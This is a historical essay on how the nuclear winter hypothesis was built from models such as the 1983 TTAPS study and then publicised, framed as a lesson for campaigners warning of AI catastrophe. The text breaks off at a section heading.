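# Nuclear winter: how a catastrophe known only from models entered politics, and what it teaches campaigns about AI

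## The arms race of the early 1980s and the idea of a nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. In this scenario, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires give off soot (black carbon), the part of smoke that absorbs light most strongly. Hot air carries some of the soot upwards. If it reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, rain can't wash it out, and it can stay there for years while winds spread it around the globe. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures drop and crops fail, so even countries that took no part in the war go hungry. In *Nuclear winter* (1988), the social scientist Brian Martin writes that the key conclusion of an international scientific review of the mid-1980s was that more people might die in those countries than in the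 ones that fought.

Nobody can test this chain as a whole without fighting the war. According to Scouras, Ice and Proper's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), researchers instead split the problem into separate processes, such as ignition, smoke production and the rise of the smoke, and work out each one from theory, computer simulation and observations of similar events. The result is a model-based projection, which is a calculation of what would happen in an event that nobody has observed. Campaigners who warn of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are also warning of an event that nobody has observed, which is why the history of nuclear winter is of interest to them.

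Some links in the chain have real-world counterparts. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) draws on wildfires, volcanic eruptions and famines, but warns that all are imperfect stand-ins. It adds that uncertainty grows along the chain, since an error in the amount of smoke carries over into the temperature and then the harvest. *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, the first volume of the mid-1980s review by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), considers the nearest precedents, the city fires of the Second World War. Those fires each covered at most 10 to 30 square kilometres, and they were few and spread over many months, so little smoke built up. A major nuclear war could start thousands of fires at once, some covering a few hundred square kilometres, and nobody has measured the smoke from a city fire that large.

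### The two arsenals

The warning came close to the peak of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States had 23,305 nuclear warheads in 1983, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Only estimates exist for the Soviet stockpile, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) put at over 40,700 warheads in 1986, the year it stopped growing. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that the world total peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and that the two countries had built about 97 percent of all warheads ever made.

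The explosive energy of these weapons is measured in megatons. One megaton equals a million tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons. Scientists outside government had to rely on estimates here too, because the US government kept its totals secret until the 1990s. SCOPE assumed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact together had about 24,000 warheads, with a total of 12,000 megatons. That is barely more warheads than the United States alone had, perhaps partly because SCOPE counted only strategic and theatre weapons.

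The United States and the Soviet Union each justified their nuclear arsenals by deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. A first strike tries to prevent retaliation by destroying the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be launched. By the early 1980s both countries had accurate missiles with several warheads each, and each suspected the other of preparing for such a strike.

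New missiles in Europe deepened the suspicion. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in response unless negotiations made them unnecessary. The first arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva the same month. Of the American missiles, Soviet leaders particularly feared the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

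Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, expanded the American strategic forces. His programme included the B-1 bomber, a new submarine missile and the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. In March 1983 he announced research into a defence against ballistic missiles. Soviet planners thought this defence could support an American first strike, since even an imperfect shield might stop the few Soviet missiles left after the attack.

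Many Americans responded by joining the nuclear freeze movement, which asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Close to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. The number of peace groups among doctors, engineers and scientists also grew. Martin argues that this revival of the peace movement helped make the atmospheric effects of nuclear war a research priority.

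### Attacks on cities and attacks on weapons

Military planners distinguish between two kinds of nuclear attack. A first strike would be an attack on weapons ("counterforce"), aimed at missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. For deterrence, nuclear powers have traditionally threatened to retaliate with an attack on cities ("countervalue"), aimed at industry and population.

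The difference matters for the climate because a silo on an open plain may have only grass or crops around it to burn, while a city holds timber, paper, oil, plastics and asphalt. SCOPE concluded that the climatic effects depended more on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres than on any other assumption about the war. City smoke is also blacker because it contains more elemental carbon, which absorbs sunlight efficiently. SCOPE estimated that elemental carbon makes up about a tenth of the smoke from forest fires, a quarter to a third of the smoke from burning wood and paper in towns, and half or more of the smoke from oil and oil products. Fewer than a hundred of the largest urban areas held 25 to 30 percent of the combustible material in the developed world, so strikes on a fairly small number of targets could produce much of the soot.

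In practice the two kinds of attack overlap. Many important military targets lie in or near cities, and SCOPE expected that even a limited attack on such targets could start large urban fires. It also noted that deterrence policy implied using many warheads against cities if a war escalated. Two wars of the same total megatonnage could therefore produce very different amounts of smoke, depending on secret war plans and decisions made in a crisis, neither of which can be worked out from atmospheric science.

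### Earlier fears: fallout and ozone

Scientists had worried about nuclear weapons and the atmosphere since before the first explosion. During the wartime bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and set off a reaction around the planet. After 1945, scientists focused on blast and heat. Martin says the full implications of radioactive fallout remained unclear until the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s because the bombs over Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded well above the ground. SCOPE estimates that an explosion at ground level draws up roughly 100,000 tonnes of soil and debris for each megaton. The larger particles fall within about a day, carrying around half of the bomb's radioactivity, while finer particles travel around the world. Public concern about fallout led the United States, the Soviet Union and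 Britain to agree in 1963 to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The next fear concerned the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball heats the air so strongly that nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides. If the fireball carries these gases into the stratosphere, they speed up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. The concern grew out of a dispute about supersonic passenger aircraft, whose exhaust contains the same gases. Some researchers looked at past nuclear tests to show that the aircraft would do little harm. Others then pointed out that a full-scale war would release far more nitrogen oxides than the tests had, and in 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of the long-term effects of such a war.

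The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had asked for that study, explained the subject to the public in a mid-1970s booklet, *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (reproduced on the website Atomic Archive). The agency thought it unlikely that particles in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. Great volcanic eruptions had thrown up large amounts of dust without catastrophically changing the world's climate, so it reasoned that the dust from a 10,000-megaton war probably would not either. It considered ozone loss "more worrisome". The comparison with volcanoes was reasonable for dust, but it did not cover soot, which absorbs far more sunlight, and nobody had yet calculated how much soot burning cities would add.

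Ozone loss attracted little press coverage in the 1970s. Martin attributes this partly to the weakness of the peace movement, which gave scientists little reason to seek publicity. The journalist Jonathan Schell changed that with a series of *New Yorker* articles and the book that followed in 1982, *The Fate of the Earth*. Schell argued that nuclear war could end human life, mainly by destroying the ozone layer. He accepted that nobody could prove this, but argued that humanity has no right to gamble with its own existence, so a real possibility of extinction should count morally as a certainty. The peace movement took up the book widely.

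### Smaller warheads and the discovery of the smoke effect

By the time Schell's readers met the ozone argument, its physical basis had weakened. Explosions above several hundred kilotons (thousandths of a megaton) put most of their nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, while the clouds from smaller ones tend to stop lower down. Both superpowers had been replacing very large bombs with more numerous, smaller warheads. According to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, the total yield of the American stockpile fell from 20,491 megatons in 1960 to 5,232 in 1983, while the number of warheads rose from 18,638 to 23,305. The average yield per warhead fell from about 1.1 megatons to about 0.22.

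Paul Crutzen and John Birks came upon the effects of smoke by accident in 1982. Crutzen was an atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany whose doctoral work had shown how nitrogen oxides regulate ozone, and Birks was a chemist at the University of Colorado. *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, was preparing a special issue on nuclear war and had asked Crutzen to write about the atmosphere. He and Birks ran the journal's war scenario through their model and found no significant loss of stratospheric ozone. While working on the problem, they thought of the smoke from the fires, and quick calculations suggested that it could block much of the sunlight. They published a rough estimate, summarised by the National Academies, that smoke from burning forests would cut the midday summer light at the ground by a factor of between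 2 and 150 over half of the Northern Hemisphere. They did not calculate how the darkness would affect temperature.

Martin overstates somewhat in writing that the case for massive ozone loss had by then "largely evaporated". SCOPE still expected a large war to reduce ozone in the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 percent, and thought that smoke might worsen the loss in ways it could not predict. But this was a much weaker basis for claiming that a war would cause human extinction. The peace movement had adopted a conclusion whose main proposed mechanism was losing scientific support, and within about a year it had a different mechanism for much the same conclusion.

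### The main people

In 1983, five American scientists concluded that the darkness after a nuclear war would also bring cold. The group and its study became known as TTAPS, from the initials of their surnames. Richard Turco, of the research firm R&D Associates in California, was the lead author and coined the phrase "nuclear winter". Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack were atmospheric scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was by far the best known of the five because of his television series *Cosmos*, and he became the main public advocate of their findings.

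The ecologist Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University, known for *The Population Bomb*, led a companion study of the effects on living things. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, took part in the early work and later argued that the climate effects would be milder. Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and to found the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered the claims exaggerated. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre published their own calculation in 1983.

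### Campaigning against a harm without victims

Some of these scientists wanted to change what governments did with nuclear weapons, so their efforts resembled what political scientists call a norm campaign. An international norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave, whether or not it is in a treaty. People who campaign for a new norm try to make governments see a practice they treat as normal as unacceptable. They usually begin by showing who suffers from it and who is responsible.

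The campaign against atmospheric testing could point to people exposed to fallout. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. Researchers later found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's milk teeth. In the 1990s people who had lost limbs to landmines spoke for the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty banning them.

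No one had witnessed a nuclear winter. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could describe the blast, the burns and the radiation sickness, but not a change in the climate, and the National Academies consider it unclear whether the two bombings had any global environmental effect. Anyone who heard the warning had to trust a calculation or the people who had made it. Opponents could question one of the assumptions without having to explain away any deaths.

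There was also some doubt about how much the warning would add to what people already feared. Sagan (1983) noted in *Foreign Affairs* that many already accepted that a full nuclear war might end civilisation, at least in the Northern Hemisphere. Martin goes further, arguing that most of the public had long expected such a war to kill most or all people on Earth. The new element was the danger to countries far from any target. Some governments in the developing world had been calling for nuclear disarmament long before 1983, and they could now add that their own people might starve because of a war between other states.

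## How the 1983 calculation worked

To calculate the effects of a nuclear winter, researchers first estimate the mass of smoke by multiplying the area of land that would burn, the amount of fuel on each hectare and the amount of smoke each tonne of fuel gives off. They then work out how much sunlight the smoke would block and how far the temperature would fall as a result. In 1982 Crutzen and Birks estimated the smoke and the loss of sunlight, using figures for forests only. A year later TTAPS included smoke from burning cities and calculated the fall in temperature.

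### Twilight at noon

Crutzen and Brauch (2016), in *Paul J. Crutzen*, reprint the *Ambio* paper, *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon*, with a short memoir by Crutzen. He recalls that he at first meant only to update older predictions of ozone loss. Birks, who had helped make some of those predictions, was spending a sabbatical year in Crutzen's department in Mainz.

The journal's scenario was a war of 5,750 megatons, fought mostly with warheads of less than one megaton. For comparison, the two also modeled the kind of war that earlier studies had assumed, with 10,000 megatons in bombs of one and ten megatons. In that run, the atmosphere north of 45 degrees lost about 65 percent of its ozone within 50 days. That result agreed with the earlier studies.

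To estimate the smoke, Crutzen and Birks assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn. That is about the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together, and roughly 20 times what wildfires burned in a normal year. They called the assumed area a working hypothesis and thought it too low. That much forest holds about 22 billion tonnes of dry plant matter. Wildfires typically burn a quarter of it, and each tonne burned gives off about 75 kilograms of particles, for a total of roughly 400 million tonnes of smoke. As a check, they scaled up the smoke from a year's wildfires in the United States and got half as much, so they worked with a range of 200 to 400 million tonnes.

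Only part of this smoke would be in the air at any one time, because they expected the fires to last two months and smoke particles stay in the air for only 5 to 10 days on average. Spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere, the airborne smoke would amount to between 0.1 and 0.5 grams above each square metre of ground. Published measurements suggested that a gram of forest smoke blocks the light falling on 4 to 9 square metres. These figures produced their estimate that midday sunlight would dim by a factor of 2 to 150. The range is wide because light falls off exponentially as smoke thickens, so a moderate uncertainty about the smoke becomes a very large one about the light.

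Past forest fires gave some support to the lower end. In September 1950 smoke from more than 100 fires in western Canada drifted across the continent and halved the sunlight in Washington. After the Minnesota fires of October 1918, an observer in Cincinnati lost sight of the sun at 3.35 in the afternoon. Neither episode involved close to a million square kilometres or lasted for weeks.

Crutzen and Birks's paper had two large gaps. One was smoke from cities and industrial centres, which they thought might be "enormously important" but left out because they lacked the information to quantify it. Crutzen returned to the problem with Galbally and Bruhl in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires* (1984), and they estimated that all the fires together could produce more than 100 million tonnes of black smoke.

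The other gap was temperature. Crutzen and Birks expected "important changes in land surface temperatures", but wrote that little could be said with confidence about the climate. They noted that the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 had put a comparable quantity of particles into the air and affected global temperatures for only a few years, though they warned that smoke and volcanic particles differ. In his memoir, Crutzen goes further and lists "strong cooling of the earth's continents" among the paper's conclusions. The paper actually predicted darkness, failed harvests across the Northern Hemisphere and the starvation of many who had survived the war.

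### From Mars to nuclear war

The temperature estimate came from researchers who had been studying dust. In 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a storm that covered the whole planet. Dust high in the Martian atmosphere absorbed sunlight, so the air around it warmed and the ground below cooled until the dust settled. Sagan recalled in the Sunday magazine *Parade* that he, Pollack and Toon then applied the same physics to Earth to calculate how much the particles from a major volcanic eruption should cool it. Their answers, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

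*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), known as the TTAPS paper, applied these volcano models to nuclear war. The models' earlier success is evidence that they handled thin layers of particles correctly. It is weaker evidence that they could handle a thick layer of black smoke, because the predicted cooling was dozens of times larger than any the group had checked on Earth. Mars offered a case of heavy dust, but it has a thin atmosphere and no oceans.

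Earlier nuclear tests offered no way to check the smoke calculation. The United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before 1963, and the obvious objection was that nobody had detected a cooling. Sagan answered this in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his article for *Foreign Affairs*, by pointing out that the explosions had been spread over many years and had taken place over desert, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires.

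### The scenarios

TTAPS calculated the effects of several dozen hypothetical wars. Sagan presented five of them in *Foreign Affairs*, keeping the group's case numbers. For uncertain quantities, the group used the values it considered most probable in the "nominal" cases, and worse values that it still considered plausible in the "severe" cases.

| Case | Total yield | Share exploded over cities and industry | Number of explosions | Smoke and dust |
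|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline: cities and weapons | 5,000 megatons | 20% | 10,400 | Inner cities and suburbs burn |
| 11. Weapons only, nominal | 3,000 megatons | 0% | 2,250 | No fires; 25,000 tonnes of fine dust per megaton |
| 14. Cities only, nominal | 100 megatons | 100% | 1,000 | Only inner cities burn |
| 16. Weapons only, severe | 5,000 megatons | 0% | 700 | No fires; 150,000 tonnes of fine dust per megaton |
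| 17. Cities and weapons, severe | 10,000 megatons | 15% | 16,160 | Only inner cities burn; dust as in case 16 |

The baseline rested on the view that a small nuclear war would escalate. Sagan argued that most military planners expected this, so studies should concentrate on wars of 5,000 to 7,000 megatons. Martin objects that TTAPS gave no detailed strategic reasoning for any of its scenarios, though he accepts that some look reasonable in general terms.

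In cases 11 and 16, dust alone caused the cooling. An explosion at ground level lifts fine soil into the stratosphere, much as a volcano does, so these cases were the closest to what the group had tested its models on. But the warheads in case 16 were less realistic. Seven hundred explosions totaling 5,000 megatons average about 7 megatons each, while the average American warhead in 1983 yielded about 0.22 megatons. Both superpowers still had some very large weapons, but a war fought only with these didn't reflect the arsenals of the time.

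### From burning cities to a mass of smoke

In the baseline war, fires burned 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities and 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs. A fifth of the 5,000 megatons fell on cities and industry, so each megaton there burned about 240 square kilometres. The Second World War had shown that cities could burn this way, but those fires were far smaller.

TTAPS assumed that the fires consumed 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre in inner cities and 15 kilograms per square metre in suburbs. In Crutzen and Birks's calculation, forest fires consumed about 5.5 kilograms per square metre.

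The group then took the share of burned material that would rise as smoke to be 1.1 percent in inner cities and 3.6 percent in suburbs. Multiplying area, fuel and smoke share gives about 13 million tonnes of smoke from the inner cities and about 124 million tonnes from the suburbs. So around nine-tenths of the city smoke in the baseline came from suburbs, where each square metre held much less fuel but the burned area was 19 times larger. The baseline total was more than 200 million tonnes, with forest and other rural fires presumably supplying the rest.

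Of the three inputs, the smoke share had the weakest basis. Sagan listed the figures without deriving them. Crutzen and Birks could take theirs from wildfires, but wartime city fires had left records of destruction and hardly any measurements of smoke. That lack of data had led the two chemists to leave cities out a year earlier. Even so, both of TTAPS's baseline shares were well below the 7.5 percent that Crutzen and Birks had used for forests, although city smoke is blacker.

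How long smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Sagan expected smoke from forest and grass fires to stay in the lower part of the troposphere, the layer of air where weather happens, and city smoke to rise at least to the upper part. If the fires merged into a firestorm, a fire so intense that it sucks in air from all sides, the column of hot air could carry some of the soot into the stratosphere. TTAPS assumed that rain would remove particles at every height in the troposphere. Sagan considered this optimistic, since the upper troposphere may be very dry after a war and soot there could take much longer to come down.

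### From smoke to sunlight: a worked example

To turn the mass of smoke into darkness, researchers use optical depth, a number for how much a layer of smoke blocks light. Its simplest form is the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by the area of light that each gram blocks. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the optical depth:

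share of direct sunlight = e^(−optical depth)

About 37 percent of direct sunlight reaches the ground at an optical depth of 1, about 14 percent at 2, and about 5 percent at 3.

This example is illustrative and does not come from TTAPS. Suppose that 150 teragrams (Tg) of soot, or 150 million tonnes, spreads evenly over half the globe, an area of about 255 million square kilometres. Each square metre then has about 0.59 grams of soot above it. If each gram absorbs as much light as falls on 5 square metres, the optical depth is 0.59 × 5, or about 2.9, and about 5 percent of direct sunlight gets through. If 5 Tg spreads evenly over the whole globe instead, each square metre has about 0.01 grams above it, the optical depth is about 0.05, and about 95 percent gets through.

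The value of 5 square metres per gram is towards the lower end of the range of 4 to 9 that Crutzen and Birks used. Their range is for extinction, which includes both the light that smoke absorbs and the light it scatters, some of which still reaches the ground. Treating the whole value as absorption is therefore a simplification. It is more reasonable for soot, which mostly absorbs light, than for forest smoke, which Crutzen and Birks took to be only a quarter soot.

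Raising the value from 4 to 9 square metres per gram would cut the share of direct sunlight getting through the 150 Tg layer from almost 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. The example assumes an even layer and a sun directly overhead. When the sun is low, its light takes a longer path through the smoke and less of it gets through. Gaps in the smoke let much more through.

### From sunlight to temperature

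Normally most sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. A thick layer of soot absorbs the sunlight several kilometres up and warms the air there instead. Infrared radiation from the ground still escapes through the smoke fairly easily, so the ground cools because it keeps losing heat while receiving very little.

TTAPS calculated this cooling with a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model has a temperature for each height but does not distinguish between locations, so it cannot simulate winds carrying heat or smoke from one place to another. The group used annual average sunlight and ran the calculation separately for land and ocean.

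According to the TTAPS abstract, in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, dust and smoke would encircle the Earth within one to two weeks. Average light could then fall to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C, a drop of about 35°C in the baseline case. For comparison, Sagan put the typical cooling in an ice age at about 10°C. The oceans would cool by a few degrees at most, because water holds so much heat. Physics Today reported at the time that large regions could stay below freezing, perhaps for months, even in summer. Sagan expected temperatures to recover over months to a few years, and full daylight to take a year or more to return in the baseline case.

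The group later described the result less dramatically. *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by Turco, Toon and colleagues, says the 1983 study projected an average land-surface cooling of 10 to 25°C, with a maximum of 30 to 35°C in the interiors of continents. The larger figures match the temperatures in the 1983 abstract, which therefore gave the result for places far from the sea without warning that coasts would be milder.

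### Choices that made the result more severe

Martin examined two papers published together in *Science* in December 1983, the TTAPS study and its biological companion by Ehrlich and colleagues. He argues that a series of technical choices in both emphasised the worst case and so "push" readers towards certain conclusions. His method comes from the sociology of science, and he says he is not judging whether the results are correct, so his list of choices doesn't show how large an error they caused.

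One of these choices was the one-dimensional model. TTAPS discussed the moderating effect of the oceans in its text, but Martin points out that most readers relied on the tables and abstract, which highlighted the extreme results for land. The model also used yearly average sunlight, so it did not show how the effects would vary by season. A war in July would darken fields full of growing crops, whereas northern land in January is already cold and has little sunlight to lose.

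Sagan acknowledged preliminary estimates that winds could reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30 percent, for instance from 40°C to 30°C, but he left this correction out of his article to provide "a small margin of safety". A margin of safety in engineering protects people from a danger that the engineer may have underestimated, but adding one to a prediction biases it. Sagan also left out two effects that would have made the outcome worse. One was the dryness of the upper troposphere. The other was that warm, sooty air above cold ground hardly mixes, so the particles would sink more slowly. A one-dimensional model could not show how these corrections would balance. That required a three-dimensional model, such as the one Covey and colleagues used in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984).

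#### The 100-megaton war

The smallest case attracted the most attention. TTAPS suggested that about 100 megatons exploded over cities could produce an average optical depth above 2 across the hemisphere for weeks. That was about 0.8 percent of the explosive energy in the world's strategic arsenals, so the case sounded like a very limited war.

The 100-megaton scenario was limited only in total yield. It had 1,000 explosions of 0.1 megatons, each nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That would use about one in 18 of the strategic warheads Sagan counted in the American and Soviet arsenals. Sagan described the targets as the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, or ten explosions per city. Martin says that people often misread the scenario as 100 bombs on 100 cities. In his reading, a vast number of cities would have to burn, each of just the right size,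 and any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

The 100-megaton case also used different inputs from the baseline. According to Sagan's notes, 3.3 percent of the burned material rose as smoke, three times the baseline share for inner cities. Sagan put the danger level at about 100 million tonnes of smoke. Even at 3.3 percent, reaching that level would take about 30,000 square kilometres of burning city centre, two and a half times the area in the 5,000-megaton baseline.

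None of this rules out the scenario, given how much fuel the largest cities hold. But the result is for an attack designed to burn cities, and other 100-megaton wars might not have the same effect.

#### The threshold

The 100-megaton case suggested that a climatic catastrophe becomes possible once a war exceeds a threshold size. Sagan placed this threshold, "very roughly", at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ground-level explosions at targets such as missile silos. He wrote that additional smoke or dust would have only minor effects below the threshold, but that the effects would worsen rapidly above it. He later based a target for reducing arsenals on this idea.

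Each added tonne of soot blocks less sunlight than the one before, so the blocking of sunlight does not by itself produce such a threshold. In the worked example, the first 25 million tonnes of soot over half the globe cut direct sunlight by 39 percentage points, while going from 75 to 100 million tonnes cuts it by only 9 more.

A threshold could still come from the way temperature or living things respond. Frost kills many crops at a fairly definite temperature, and Sagan noted that plants need a minimum amount of light for photosynthesis to keep pace with their metabolism. But these limits vary between crops, regions and seasons, so worldwide they would probably form a range rather than a single threshold. One of Sagan's own cases also suggests a range. He put the threshold for fine dust at about 100 million tonnes. The 3,000-megaton attack on weapons raised only about 75 million, yet he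 reported that even the mildest of his five cases cooled the land by about 10°C.

One reason the threshold looked sharper than it was, according to Martin, is that the TTAPS scenarios covered a wide range of megatonnage but produced fairly similar amounts of soot. If the scenarios had varied more in soot, he argues, the outcome would have seemed more sensitive to which targets were hit. He says later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. He adds that the idea was convenient for policy because governments could aim to bring their arsenals below the threshold.

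He also reports, citing the climate modeller Michael MacCracken, that TTAPS used a baseline of 10,000 megatons in their draft. After other scientists commented, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and at the same time reduced the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the climatic consequences of the baseline stayed the same. A war of 5,000 megatons may well have been the more sensible choice, and MacCracken's account does not establish why the group made it. It does show that the headline result depended heavily on assumptions about the smoke and little on the megatonnage.

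#### Ehrlich and colleagues on extinction

The companion paper, by Ehrlich and 19 co-authors including Sagan, took as its reference the most severe of the five cases, with 10,000 megatons and 16,160 explosions. Sagan wrote that average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere fell in that case to about 0.1 percent of normal, too dark for any photosynthesis. In the baseline case, it fell to a few percent. Martin adds that Ehrlich and colleagues applied the TTAPS land temperatures to the whole globe, although the oceans would have kept many places much warmer.

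They concluded from the accumulated hazards that human extinction might occur. Martin found that they raised this possibility only in the summary and conclusion, and didn't explain how everyone would die. He says they should have considered Tasmania, an island in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be weakest. It has plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to feed its small population through a failed harvest. He also notes that they left out ways people could adapt. Rich countries could stretch their food stocks by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, and poor countries could grow food on land then used for export crops.

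A claim of extinction covers every inhabited place, so the people making it needed to address examples like Tasmania. The example does not prove that people would survive, and Martin does not work out how Tasmania's population would cope with years of disruption. The TTAPS abstract was worded more carefully than the extinction claim, describing long-term exposure to cold, darkness and radioactivity as "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species".

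#### Why the scientists showed severe cases

Both groups stated their assumptions openly. TTAPS called its results "necessarily imprecise" because many different wars were possible and many physical quantities were uncertain. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the calculations were not, and could not be, "assured prognostications", and that the outcome could be milder or worse. Some assumptions made the result less severe, such as the rain at every height and the attacks on missile silos in which, as Sagan put it, "not a blade of grass is burned".

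Ehrlich and colleagues said they chose the 10,000-megaton case for its policy implications. They thought decision-makers needed to know the possible consequences of the wars most likely to cause long-term harm. Martin traces much of the dispute to this reasoning. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter believed they had to show that the worst outcomes were possible. Their critics wanted to know which outcome was most likely, and expected the other side to prove with a high degree of certainty that a nuclear winter would occur.

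It is reasonable to study severe cases of a danger this large, since a government would want to know about a catastrophe even if it had only a modest chance of happening. But this works only if people who cite the results say that the cases were severe. Readers of *Science* could look up which scenario produced a given temperature, but someone who heard only that 100 megatons might bring on a nuclear winter could not know that the scenario assumed a thousand explosions.

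## How the warning was brought to the public

On 30 October 1983 Sagan described the 100-megaton war in *Parade*, a magazine that millions of Americans got with their Sunday newspaper. He wrote that "a mere 100 megatons" exploded over cities could bring cold and darkness almost as severe as those from a 5,000-megaton war. He did not mention that the scenario assumed a thousand explosions. Ordinary readers could not look up the scenario until *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, almost eight weeks later. By then the group had presented its results at a Washington conference, and Sagan had discussed nuclear war on national television.

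### The review and the publicity firm

The first obstacle was inside NASA. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at its Ames Research Center, whose director, Clarence Syvertson, was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. NASA also worried that political retaliation might cost it funding. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Pollack called Sagan, who persuaded Syvertson to drop his objections. The writer David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, says the group needed Sagan's public standing to get through the controversy. In his account, Sagan knew the research intimately but was not a major scientific contributor.

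Almost 100 scientists met privately in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983 to review the findings. Ehrlich and his 19 co-authors wrote their paper on the biological effects after this meeting, and Sagan submitted the TTAPS paper to *Science*.

The organisers of the Washington conference hired a public relations firm, Porter Novelli, in the same month, so they can't have waited long for the reviewers' verdict, if they waited at all. The fullest account of the firm's work comes from a hostile source, *Reason* magazine's *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), but it relies on an interview that the firm's chairman, Jack Porter, gave to a newsletter for science writers. Porter put the final cost of the campaign at $100,000, which is consistent with Martin's minimum of "many tens of thousands of dollars". The organisers paid the firm, but neither account names their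 donors.

For this money the firm promoted the conference and tried to interest *Parade* and the *Phil Donahue Show*, a popular talk show. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a thesis on the media campaign, adds that the firm recruited artists to paint the effects and helped set up the satellite link with Moscow. The campaign also had some luck with the news. A week before the conference, a bomb killed American marines in Beirut and the United States invaded Grenada. Porter at first saw both events as competition for coverage. But the military restricted reporting on the invasion, and he thought reporters came back from Grenada short of material and needing another story.

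### Sagan in *Parade*

The magazine's cover showed the globe half in grey shadow and dotted with snow, beside the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" Pictures inside showed the clouds spreading, the cold setting in and finally the whole Earth covered. Sagan warned readers that some of what followed was horrifying and asked them not to turn away. He then described land temperatures of −25°C, the loss of virtually all crops and farm animals in the Northern Hemisphere, and "a real possibility" of human extinction.

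Some of Sagan's *Parade* article was looser than his writing for specialists. He gave the yield of a more or less typical strategic warhead as two megatons, but in *Foreign Affairs* that winter he put it at half a megaton. The totals he gave in *Parade* for all American and Soviet weapons average only about a quarter of a megaton per weapon. He was careful on other points. He said narrow strips of coastline would escape the deep cold, wrote that nuclear war could be treated "only theoretically", and conceded that the group might have left out something important.

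Sagan also argued that any error would probably understate the danger. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test had about double the expected yield, and the wind shifted at the last minute. Fallout reached the atoll of Rongelap, more than 200 kilometres away, where most of the children later developed thyroid nodules and other illnesses. Scientists had also not foreseen that explosions in space would disable satellites, or that fireballs could destroy ozone. Sagan asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better or worse than calculated.

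This is a fair reason to take an uncertain danger seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether the next estimate will be too low or too high. Sagan chose cases where the harm turned out larger than expected. He could also have cited the wartime fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which proved groundless, or the ozone danger itself, which had shrunk as warheads became smaller.

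The article gave its readers little to do. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested that they write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* offered to deliver the letters. Powell finds a "striking dissonance" between a threat to the species and the proposed remedy of writing two letters. Sagan published a second *Parade* article, *We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter*, in September 1984, and in Powell's reading all its recommendations were for governments and armed forces.

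#### How many people saw it

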